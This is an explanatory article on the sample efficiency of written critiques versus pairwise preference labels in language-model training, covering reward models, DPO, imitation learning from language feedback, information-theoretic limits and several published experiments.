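# Sample efficiency of written critiques compared with pairwise preference labels

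## The two kinds of label and how their efficiency is measured

Written critiques and pairwise preference labels are two forms of human feedback for training language models. After initial training on large amounts of text, a model writes fluently, but some of its output is false, offensive or irrelevant. Developers correct this by having people, usually paid annotators, judge samples of the output. For a pairwise preference label, also called a comparison, an annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better. For a written critique, an annotator reads one output and describes in free text what is wrong with it or how to improve it.

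Pairwise comparisons are the standard kind of label. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, started the present debate by arguing that a comparison conveys limited information about human preferences "per human evaluation" and that a critique conveys more. As evidence, they trained a model on only 100 critiques to summarize about as well as people do. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agree that comparisons carry relatively little information per label, but add that people find them easier to give than numerical ratings. Which label is more efficient depends on whether one counts the number of labels, the minutes of human work, or the total cost including computation.

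### A forum post, two summaries and a critique

Much of the early work uses one task, summarizing posts from the internet forum Reddit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a short example based on a post by a young man about to go on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he is nervous and wants tips. Summary A, by a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes a question about what to bring and do. Summary B, by a model trained on comparisons, mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves, and ends with a thank-you to the reader.

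An annotator who compares the two would probably record only that B is better. This label doesn't show whether the reason was the first date, the cycling, the nerves or the polite ending. An annotator who criticizes A might write, "The summary should mention that this is the writer's first date ever." This critique identifies the defect and implies how to fix it, but it contains no information about B or about whether A is acceptable as it stands.

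Real critiques are often longer than this. In the 2022 experiment, two of the researchers wrote the critiques, and a single one could list four or five omissions. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators wrote them and were instructed to address the single most important shortcoming of the summary. Those critiques averaged about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 77% concerned coverage, meaning something important that the summary left out. A critique is therefore a less standardized unit than a comparison, and counts of critiques from different experiments are not directly comparable.

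### From a comparison to a training signal

Most methods interpret comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the probability of an annotator preferring output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the scores of all outputs for a prompt changes no prediction. The label in the running example is therefore evidence that B scores higher than A, but not of how good either is in absolute terms.

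The formula also allows for annotator error. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that it follows from assuming that the annotator perceives each score with some random noise, and that a multiplier on the scores (the "rationality coefficient") can represent how careful the annotator is. Some such allowance is necessary because the researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 73% of the pairs they checked.

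Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model gives both summaries the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred summary scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the model changes most in response to pairs it ranks wrongly. Many labels that each carry little information can together train the model to give a useful signal, including on summaries that no person has read.

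Reinforcement learning is the best-known way of using these scores. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Stiennon and colleagues maximized the quantity

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the post, y the summary, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, with β setting its strength. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model had its training. Without such a restraint there is a danger of over-optimization, which is training against a reward model past the point where true quality starts to fall.

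A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer generates N outputs with the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

It is also possible to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized objective above has a known best solution, π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), in which Z(x) is a normalizing factor that depends on the prompt alone. Solving this for the score gives

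r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Both outputs in a comparison share a prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The resulting loss contains only probabilities from the language model itself, so each comparison can be used to train that model directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* presents this as a way to reach the same optimum that reinforcement learning is meant to find. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) starts from the same two formulas but treats the equivalence as dependent on an implicit assumption.

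### From a critique to a training signal

A critique has no obvious place in such a loss because it is neither a score nor an example of good output. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which the 2023 paper defines, therefore converts the critique into an example. In the running case, a model called the refiner receives the post, summary A and the critique, and writes several new versions of the summary, called refinements. A scoring procedure selects the refinement that best incorporates the critique. The developer then fine-tunes the original model to produce that refinement when given only the post. The cycle can repeat with critiques of the improved model's summaries.

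In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues generated 20 refinements and selected the one whose embedding (a numerical representation of its meaning) was closest to the critique's. In 2023, they generated five. They then asked a language model whether each was an improvement, wording the question five different ways, and selected the refinement with the highest average probability of a "yes".

The last step of ILF trains the model on the refinement without the critique's text, so the critique affects the model only through the refiner's changes. The model also learns from changes the critique didn't ask for. If the refiner overlooks the remark about the first date but improves the grammar, the model learns from the improved grammar and not from the remark. The refiner must be capable enough to act on criticism, and it may be a stronger model than the one being trained. A gain from ILF therefore depends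 on both the annotator and the refiner, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to the critique.

Critiques can also be used to train a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues list natural language among the types of feedback that are enough on their own to learn a reward model, though they use the word "critique" only for a direct verdict, such as good or bad, on one piece of behaviour. Some researchers extract a positive or negative sentiment from the text, while others have a language model write the reward function as code and revise it in response to comments. A refinement also provides a comparison, if one assumes that it is better than the output it replaced.

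The two kinds of label are hardest to separate in *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studies how to tune a system, such as the design of a car body, to a decision maker's wishes. The decision maker comments in free text on the results so far and on general goals. A language model then reads all the comments so far and labels pairs of results by which one the decision maker would prefer, up to 64 pairs per round in the main experiments. A statistical model learns from those pairs much as a reward model would. Free text counts as more efficient here because one message can let the language model label many pairs that the decision maker never had to compare.

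### Per label, per minute and per unit of cost

Label efficiency is the performance gained per annotation, whatever the annotation's length, and is the sense closest to the original phrase "per human evaluation". It can conveniently be expressed as an exchange rate, the number of comparisons needed to match the gain from one critique in a given experiment. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that one message per round can outperform 8 to 16 comparisons, with a language model playing the decision maker. They caution that the effort behind a message is hard to measure against the effort behind a comparison.

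Time efficiency is the performance gained per minute of annotator work. Suppose a critique takes r times as long as a comparison (this r is unrelated to the score r above) and the exchange rate is k, so that a developer needs either n critiques or k·n comparisons to reach a given level of performance. If a comparison takes t minutes, the critiques take n·r·t minutes and the comparisons take k·n·t. The critiques save time only if k is greater than r, meaning that one critique replaces more than r comparisons. In the 2023 annotation project, r was about three.

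Total cost also includes computation. With ILF, a developer pays for generating several refinements per critique, scoring them, and fine-tuning. Comparisons may require a reward model and a reinforcement learning run. Best-of-N sampling avoids that run but multiplies the cost of every output the system produces, so its cost grows with use. If w is the annotator's pay per minute and m is the computation cost per label, including a share of the training runs, the price of one label is w × minutes + m. Critiques are cheaper when k exceeds the price of a critique divided by the price of a comparison.

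A hypothetical example shows how much the three measures can differ. Suppose 100 critiques and 200 comparisons bring the same model to the same quality, so k is 2. Suppose also that a critique takes three minutes and a comparison takes one, and that annotators earn $0.50 a minute. Computation costs $0.20 per critique and $0.45 per comparison.

| | Written critiques | Pairwise preference labels |
|---|---|---|
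| Labels needed | 100 | 200 |
| Annotator time | 300 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Annotator pay | $150 | $100 |
| Computation | $20 | $90 |
| Total cost | $170 | $190 |

Written critiques are more efficient than pairwise comparisons per label, but less efficient per minute. Critiques also cost less in total, though comparisons would cost less if the reward model were slightly cheaper.

Many experiments give both methods the same number of labels. If the critiques do better, k is greater than 1. But k may still not be greater than r, because if r is 3, the critiques took three times as much human work as the preference labels.

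k varies with the number of labels used to measure it, because a reward model needs a certain amount of data to be useful. In the 2023 experiments of Scheurer and colleagues, a reward model trained on 100 comparisons picked the summary that people preferred 53.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 67.2% with 1,000 comparisons and 73.4% with 5,000. An exchange rate measured at 100 labels may therefore make critiques look more efficient than one measured at 5,000.

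### What counts as a gain

All three measures require a way to score performance. This is usually the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one method's output to another's, with ties counted as half. A win rate can reflect qualities other than the intended one. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for summary length, the preference for their models over human-written references dropped by about 5%, though their largest model still won about 65% of the time.

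Critiques raise a further difficulty because an output can fix what the critic complained about and still lose a comparison with another output. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares responses that a model revised with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback resolved the user's complaint more often, but a language model judge preferred the ones made without it in most settings. The exception was synthetic data with the smaller of the two revising models. The same data can therefore give a critique a positive or negative value, depending on whether it is scored by complaints resolved or by win rate, even before accounting for time or cost.

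### The kinds of evidence

Different research designs inform different terms of the break-even rule. Information theory can set an upper limit on how much information one label of either kind carries, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it a training method uses. An experiment with a few dozen or a few hundred critiques can show that so few are enough for some improvement, but it can't establish an exchange rate between critiques and preference labels unless it also includes a group trained on preference labels.

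Head-to-head experiments with human annotators come closest to measuring k, but they usually compare whole procedures, such as ILF and best-of-N sampling, which differ in more than the kind of label. Ablations, which remove one component at a time, can separate the effects of these differences. The most informative ablation has the refiner improve the output without seeing a critique, since any improvement that remains can't come from the annotator. Studies that add critiques to reward model training hold more of the procedure fixed, but they measure how much a critique adds to a comparison, which may differ from its value as a replacement for one.

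The ratio r has to be measured by timing people as they annotate. Simulated annotators (language models or known formulas that stand in for the human) cannot be used to measure it, though they allow many repetitions and an exact measure of success. Their critiques may also be better informed than a person's. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments, for example, the simulated decision maker had a written description of the function the system was trying to discover.

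## Theory: how much information each label can carry

The case for critiques began with the claim that a comparison conveys little information. Information theory makes this claim precise by measuring uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. A label Y whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has an entropy, or total uncertainty, of

H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

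The information that the label carries about the annotator's preferences, θ, is

I(θ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|θ).

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that would remain for someone who knew the preferences exactly. It can't be negative, so the information can't exceed H(Y). One comparison therefore carries at most one bit, because it has only two possible values and the entropy of a two-valued label is highest, at exactly one bit, when both values are equally likely.

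This ceiling implies a minimum number of labels. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) considers n items, each with a position in d dimensions, for which about n^(2d) different rankings are possible. Identifying one of them takes about 2d·log₂ n bits, so it requires at least about that many comparisons. Reaching this minimum requires every comparison to split the remaining rankings evenly. Binary search does this in one dimension, but such even splits are generally impossible in more dimensions.

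Most comparisons carry less than one bit of information. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) interprets the formula for I(θ; Y) as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it. In its example, a robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, so the robot can't predict the answer. But the user can't tell the two speeds apart and answers more or less at random, so the label carries almost no information. A label also carries no information if the robot could already predict the answer.

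### The effect of noise

The simplest model of annotator error is the binary symmetric channel, in which every label is right with the same probability p. The most information that one such label can carry is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Probability that the label is right | Maximum bits per label | Minimum labels per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 81% | 0.30 | 3.4 |
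| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |

The information in a preference label falls much faster than its accuracy. A label that is right 81% of the time carries less than a third of the bit it would carry if it were always right. Near 50% accuracy, the information shrinks with the square of the margin over chance.

Published agreement rates are only a proxy for the accuracy in this formula. If two annotators are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an accuracy of 81% produces an agreement of only 69%. Under the same assumptions, the 73% agreement among the researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues implies an accuracy of 84% and up to 0.36 bits per label, whereas treating 73% as the accuracy gives 0.16. Agreement can also overstate accuracy, for example if both annotators are biased towards longer summaries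 and therefore agree on wrong answers. Some disagreements are also differences of taste, with no single right answer.

Agreement varies between tasks too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses from the public HH-RLHF dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. In the original dataset, researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time.

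Assuming a uniform error rate is also a simplification, since under the Bradley-Terry model errors are most common when two scores are close. Wu tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by reversing 30% of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the models' signal, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Two sets of labels with the same average accuracy can therefore differ greatly in value.

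### What the one-bit ceiling leaves out

A single pairwise label carries at most one bit, but annotators can give richer judgments. There are K! ways to rank K outputs, so a full ranking carries up to log₂(K!) bits, or 4.6 bits when K is 4. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise labels but carries fewer than six bits, because 40 of the 64 possible combinations of labels are inconsistent. Picking only the best of four outputs carries up to two bits, and a rating on a seven-point scale carries up to 2.8. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) notes that preferences contain less information than ratings, but that some researchers have found them easier for people to give and more accurate.

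The ceiling also covers only the annotator's contribution, and the texts in a comparison affect training as well. Direct preference optimization makes this visible. Let s(y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] be the score that the language model implicitly gives to output y. Differentiating the loss shows that each label moves the model in the direction

β · σ(s(rejected) − s(preferred)) · ∇[log π(preferred|x) − log π(rejected|x)].

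The part in square brackets depends on every token of both texts. At the start of training, π equals π₀, both scores are zero, and the σ term is one half whichever output the annotator prefers. Switching the label then only reverses the direction of the update, so the annotator's single bit selects one of two opposite updates, each of which may involve hundreds of tokens.

How much the model can gain from those tokens depends on who wrote them. If the model being trained produced both outputs, it could already write either one. If a person or a stronger model wrote the preferred output, the comparison also contains a demonstration. The model may then learn far more than one bit from the comparison, with most of that information coming from the writer rather than the annotator.

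### Why length does not measure information

The upper limit on information is much higher for a critique than for a comparison. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token could carry up to 15.6 bits, so a critique of 20 tokens, the average in the 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, could carry up to 312 bits. Almost none of this is information about preferences. An annotator who wants the summary to mention the first date could write "say that it's his first date", "the first date is missing" or dozens of other sentences. The choice of wording adds equally to the critique's entropy, H(Y), and to H(Y|θ), so it cancels when the second is subtracted from the first.

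Counting the distinct complaints a learner could tell apart is more useful than counting words. If a summary has eight possible defects and the annotator names the worst, the critique carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about which one it is, regardless of length. It carries less if the learner can predict the complaint. In the 2023 data, 77% of critiques concerned coverage, so learning whether a critique concerns coverage provides only 0.78 bits on average. Most of the useful content must be in the details of what the summary omitted.

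The details in a critique may not apply to other examples. A remark about the first date is very informative about one summary, but nearly useless for summaries of other posts unless the learner infers a general rule from it, such as including the facts that make the writer's situation unusual. Comparisons have the same problem, because the learner must also guess which differences between two summaries matter in general.

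### Information lost on the way to the model

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no processing step can add information about the original source. In ILF, the critique reaches the model only through the refinement. Taking the post, the original summary and the refiner as given, it follows that

I(θ; trained model) ≤ I(θ; refinement) ≤ I(θ; critique).

Suppose a critique names one of eight equally likely defects, which carries 3 bits, and the refiner fixes the defect 60% of the time and otherwise returns the summary unchanged. The refinement then carries 1.8 bits on average, and further training can't recover the rest. The same limit applies to comparisons, because a language model trained against a reward model gains only the information the reward model extracted from the labels.

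The inequality limits what the model learns about the annotator's preferences, but not how much it improves, since the refiner may also correct faults that nobody mentioned. Deriving many pairwise labels from one comment, as the system of Kobalczyk and colleagues does, adds no information about the decision maker's wishes, so the high exchange rate in their experiments depends on the comments being informative.

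### An example with six features

The difference between the two labels is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of d features,

r(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + w_dφ_d(y).

For a summary, the features φ might measure coverage, brevity or politeness, and the unknown weights w are how much the annotator values each one. Without noise, a comparison between a and b reveals only whether the weighted sum of their feature differences is positive or negative. This rules out every w that would have produced the opposite answer.

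Suppose there are six features and only one matters, though it could count for or against a summary. That leaves 12 possibilities, or 3.6 bits of uncertainty. A learner who can design the pairs might proceed as follows:

1. Compare a summary that is high on all six features with one that is low on all six. The answer shows whether the important feature counts for or against a summary, leaving six possibilities.
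2. Compare a summary that is high on features 1 to 3 and low on the others with its opposite. This leaves three.
3. Split those three in the same way, leaving one or two.
4. If two remain, make one more comparison.

A critique such as "this is too long" can name both the feature and the direction, so it can replace up to four comparisons. If the comparisons are right only 81% of the time, each carries much less information, and the learner needs at least about 12 to learn the same thing. At 70%, it needs about 30.

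The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of features. With 60 features there would be 120 possibilities, and seven noise-free comparisons would be enough. However, the learner must design each pair, and two samples from a language model are unlikely to differ in the way required. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends actively generating the pairs to make better use of each bit, while keeping the options easy for a person to judge.

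The critique has a smaller advantage when many features matter. If each of the six weights can be −2, −1, 1 or 2, there are 4,032 combinations that differ by more than overall scale, so the learner needs about 12 bits to identify the right one. A critique that names one feature and a direction has only 12 possible values, so it carries at most 3.6 bits, less than a third of what the learner needs.

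The annotator's choice of complaint is itself evidence about the weights. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses this evidence to train robots, and also tests the method with human users. When someone tells a robot to move farther from the stove, the system derives several Bradley-Terry comparisons from that one sentence. It infers that the person prefers the corrected movement to the original, and also to the corrections that other comments would have produced, since the person could have made any of those comments instead.

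An older line of theory reaches a similar result for classification. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) generalizes a protocol in which a learner who mislabels an example receives the right label and a feature that distinguishes the example from one the learner had thought similar. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) proved mistake bounds that don't depend on the number of features, even when the annotator is imperfect.

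### Tests of feature-level feedback

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the linear case directly. The main task was to learn which mushrooms someone prefers. Each mushroom had six features, such as color and smell, with three possible values each, and its true score depended on one, three or all six features. The researchers compared ordinary pairwise labels with two additions, one where the annotator also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and another where the annotator described which features mattered.

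The researchers assumed that any feature the annotator didn't mention was irrelevant to the choice. They could then swap that feature's values between the two mushrooms, keep the label, and add the result as a new training example. If someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one because of its color, they should also prefer a heavy green one to a light red one.

In simulations with error-free labels, combining both additions produced an accurate reward model from the fewest pairs, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, as expected from the six-feature example. Unsurprisingly, richer labels did better at an equal number of pairs. An ordinary label carries at most one bit, while judging six features separately adds at most six more, and marking each as relevant or not adds at most another six. The experiment shows that a training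 method can use some of this extra information, but not that a bit from a description is more useful than a bit from a comparison.

A second task used real descriptions of flight preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The combined method again beat ordinary comparisons across 20 randomly chosen reward functions.

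Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each type of query, and each person answered 30 queries. The results broadly matched the simulations. People who judged every feature separately took significantly longer than those who gave ordinary comparisons. People who gave a comparison and also described the important features did not take significantly longer, but with groups of 12 the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also applied a scoring rule that the researchers had trained them to calculate with, rather than expressing their own preferences, so they knew exactly which features mattered.

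Every annotator in these experiments still chose between two options, so the results support adding descriptions to comparisons more directly than replacing comparisons with critiques. The method would also be harder to apply to summaries. It needs a score that divides into separate features and a way to swap those features, and the researchers acknowledge that swapping a feature such as toxicity between two texts may be difficult.

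### A formal theory of learning from language

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a linear reward. In this setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as an answer to a problem, and receives a comment on it. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1 that the agent never sees. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each a text that fully describes the task, and tries to identify actions with high reward.

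Their guarantee relies on three assumptions, as well as on the true hypothesis being in the set:

1. Given any hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of every action.
2. The agent has a verifier, which assigns zero loss to a hypothesis that is consistent with a comment and a positive loss to one that isn't.
3. The feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest expected loss even if individual comments are noisy.

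The difficulty of a problem depends on its transfer eluder dimension. An action is "dependent" on earlier actions if any two hypotheses that the comments on those actions can't distinguish, to within ε², predict the same reward for the new action, to within ε. Otherwise it is independent, and trying it could still reveal something new about the reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it. If it is small, a few comments are enough to determine the rewards of all actions.

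They illustrate this with a problem whose solution has L steps, each with |S| options. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the order of magnitude of the upper bounds they derive, along with an example with five steps of ten options each.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
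| Position of the first mistake | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| First mistake and its correction | L | 5 |
| Complete solution | 1 | 1 |

Adding a step multiplies the first row by ten but adds only ten to the second, which is the sense in which language can be exponentially faster than reward. A random attempt fails 99,999 times in 100,000, so learning that it failed gives almost no information. On average, the reward from a first attempt carries about 0.0002 bits (its entropy), while the solution contains 16.6 bits.

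Pairwise comparisons can avoid this weakness. If an annotator prefers whichever solution stays correct for longer, the learner can keep the steps it already knows and compare the ten options for the next step, keeping the winner each time. The right option beats every wrong one, so nine comparisons identify each step and 45 identify the whole solution. Feedback that gives the position of the first mistake takes about as many labels. The exponential result therefore establishes an advantage for language feedback over an all-or-nothing reward, but not an exponential advantage over preference labels. Critiques that supply the correction would still need only about one-ninth as many labels as these comparisons.

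If feedback allows the verifier to distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, learning from language is no harder than learning from the reward itself, as measured by these dimensions. The HELiX algorithm eliminates hypotheses that conflict with the comments. Its total shortfall in reward after T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, so its average shortfall per round tends towards zero.

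Xu and colleagues also tested a version of HELiX built on a language model in Battleship and Minesweeper, where it earned more reward than standard step-by-step prompting. Both methods received the same, always accurate feedback from the game, so the results compare the algorithms and provide no evidence on the relative value of language and other labels.

### Vague and mistaken critiques

Human critiques often don't meet these assumptions. "This could be better" is consistent with almost every hypothesis, so the verifier can eliminate very few. In the extreme case of random text, the transfer eluder dimension is infinite. Even a specific critique may not satisfy the condition under which learning from language is no harder than learning from reward. Two hypotheses can both imply that the missing first date is the summary's worst defect but differ on whether the summary is still acceptable,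 and the critique can't distinguish between them.

Random mistakes are less of a problem because they tend to be spread across different wrong answers, so the correct answer is still the most common. In the case where one of six features matters, suppose the annotator names the wrong feature or direction 30% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the 11 wrong answers. The critique still carries up to 1.7 bits, while a pairwise comparison with the same error rate carries 0.12. A critique would have to be wrong about 70% of the time to carry as little information as a comparison that is right 81% of the time.

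Systematic mistakes do more damage. Annotators may complain about awkward grammar because it is easy to notice, even if an omission matters more. The hypothesis that grammar matters most would then fit the critiques better than the true hypothesis does, which would violate the third assumption. Xu and colleagues show that their bound still holds if the true hypothesis has a loss within a small amount Δ of the lowest, but with an added term that grows by order √Δ each round. If Δ is 0.01, the agent could keep losing roughly 0.1 in reward per round however many critiques it receives. For classification, Sabato (2022) proved in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* that the number of mistakes the learner makes need grow only linearly with the number of times the teacher breaks the protocol, whereas earlier bounds were quadratic.

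Methods that derive many labels from one critique can magnify such errors. If someone mentions the robot's speed only because it caught their attention, the system of Yang and colleagues infers several false preferences at once. The swapping method of Peng and colleagues has a similar weakness, since its training data marks a feature as irrelevant if the annotator forgot to mention it.

Some evidence also suggests that people's written reasons don't always reflect their judgments. In a study by Wu, participants chose the better of two responses, then explained their choice on a separate page. In 200 cases the page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and they noticed only 9% of the time. The explanations they wrote without noticing were indistinguishable in length and timing from genuine ones. One participant, who had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star,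 praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. Other explanations still matched the original choice, so not all the reasons were invented. Someone who criticizes a single output may also be less prone to this error than these participants, who were defending a choice they believed they had made.

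## Demonstrations with small numbers of critiques

A critique can in theory provide more information than a comparison, but only if the training method can turn its content into better output. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups reported large improvements using between 100 and about 1,300 critiques. They compared their models with the starting model, with models trained on examples, or with models that used critiques in other ways. Only Scheurer and colleagues (2023) also tested equal numbers of human preference labels, which they used to train a reward model for best-of-N sampling. The models in these studies, such as GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

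### The first 100 critiques

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues first tested whether language models could act on criticism. They gave models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones and change nothing else. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the next largest and about 1% for the two smallest. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, showed a similar pattern. The researchers therefore used only the largest models.

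In the main experiment, InstructGPT summarized 100 Reddit posts and then refined its summaries using the researchers' critiques. OpenAI didn't let customers fine-tune InstructGPT, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected refinements. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 on InstructGPT's 100 original summaries. One of the researchers then ranked summaries of 100 new posts, including those that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

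| Source of the summary | Win rate over Reddit users' summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 refinements | 51.0 ± 5.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 original summaries | 44.0 ± 5.0% |
| InstructGPT | 35.0 ± 4.8% |
| GPT-3 | 19.0 ± 3.9% |

The margins are standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the true win rate of the model trained on refinements could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 61%. Its lead of 32 points over plain GPT-3 is about five standard errors, too large to be due to chance. But the control gained 25 of those 32 points without any critiques, by imitating InstructGPT.

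That leaves 7 points attributable to the critiques. If the two win rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5.0² + 5.0²), or about 7 points, which is as large as the difference. A direct comparison gives a slightly clearer result. The model trained on refinements beat the control 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 57% from 50% would take about 400 test posts.

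The critiques were also unusually detailed. One of InstructGPT's summaries was a single question, whether the author should ask her "committed boyfriend" if he had lied about visiting an old flame. In about 100 words, the critique's writer objected to "committed" and wanted the summary to add that the visit would have happened about four months into the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied before. The selected refinement followed all of this except for the number of months. A critique like this is close to a demonstration, because it almost dictates the ideal summary.

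### A retest with paid annotators

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiment with critiques from paid annotators and 698 test posts. With 100 critiques, the ILF model had a win rate of 19.6 ± 1.5% against human-written summaries, the same as a model fine-tuned on 100 original summaries. The instruction-tuned model, which the researchers now called FeedME, achieved 22.5 ± 1.6% with no further training.

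All three figures are low partly because the annotators had written new reference summaries, which judges preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. This doesn't explain why ILF scored lower than FeedME, since both were compared with the same references.

The tie with the control is compatible with the 2022 result. The earlier advantage was 7 points with a standard error of about 7, and the new difference was zero with a standard error of about 2, so a small true advantage would fit both. The comparison with the instruction-tuned model changed more, from a 16-point lead to a 3-point deficit, and chance alone would rarely produce a reversal that large.

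The researchers suspect that the critiques were a major cause. In 2022, the annotation instructions asked for ways to improve the summary, so the critiques often described what the ideal text would contain. The paid annotators had no such instruction, and their critiques were more varied. As evidence, the researchers report that the 2022 method of selecting refinements by their similarity to the critique beat random selection only 48.3 ± 3.0% of the time on the new critiques.

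The researchers list seven differences between the two experiments, including the selection method, the judges, the prompts and the training settings. Because all seven changed together, the retest can't show which of them mattered. The training settings are a plausible explanation, since the researchers trained GPT-3 on the 100 refinements for four passes in 2022 but only one in 2023. They had chosen a single pass because it worked best for training on human-written summaries. ILF overtook both alternatives with 5,000 critiques, so the disappointing result applies to the small sample and not to the method in general.

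The 2023 study also tested whether small batches of critiques are more useful when they address the newest model's summaries. After training on 100 refinements, the model summarized 100 more posts, people criticized those summaries, and training continued on the new refinements. Judges compared the result with a model trained from scratch on the same number of refinements, all from the first round. The model trained in two rounds won 49.4 ± 1.9% of the time and the model trained in three rounds won 50.9 ± 1.9%, so the fresh critiques brought no measurable benefit.

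The researchers then pooled the refinements from all three rounds and used them to train a new copy of GPT-3, which won 55.6 ± 1.9% of the time. They suspect continued training had erased some of what the model learned in earlier rounds, which pooling would avoid. But pooling only two rounds gave a win rate of 48.9%, and they couldn't explain why.

### Critiques of computer code

Code is easier to evaluate than summaries because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. They used Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 short programming exercises, and proceeded as follows:

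1. The model attempted each exercise 30 times and failed every time on 321 of them.
2. For these exercises, paid annotators picked a wrong program that looked easy to fix. They described what was wrong and how to fix it, and also wrote a corrected version.
3. The researchers trained a second copy of the model as the refiner, using 44 critiques and the matching corrected programs.
4. The refiner received the critiques for another 128 exercises and made 30 attempts at each. For 61% of the exercises, at least one attempt passed all the tests.
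5. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on one passing program for each of these 78 exercises.

They then tested the model on 100 other exercises. The table gives the estimated chance that a single program passes and the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Training data | One program | Ten programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' corrected programs | 33% | 68% |
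| Refinements based on human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's refinements, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's refinements, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

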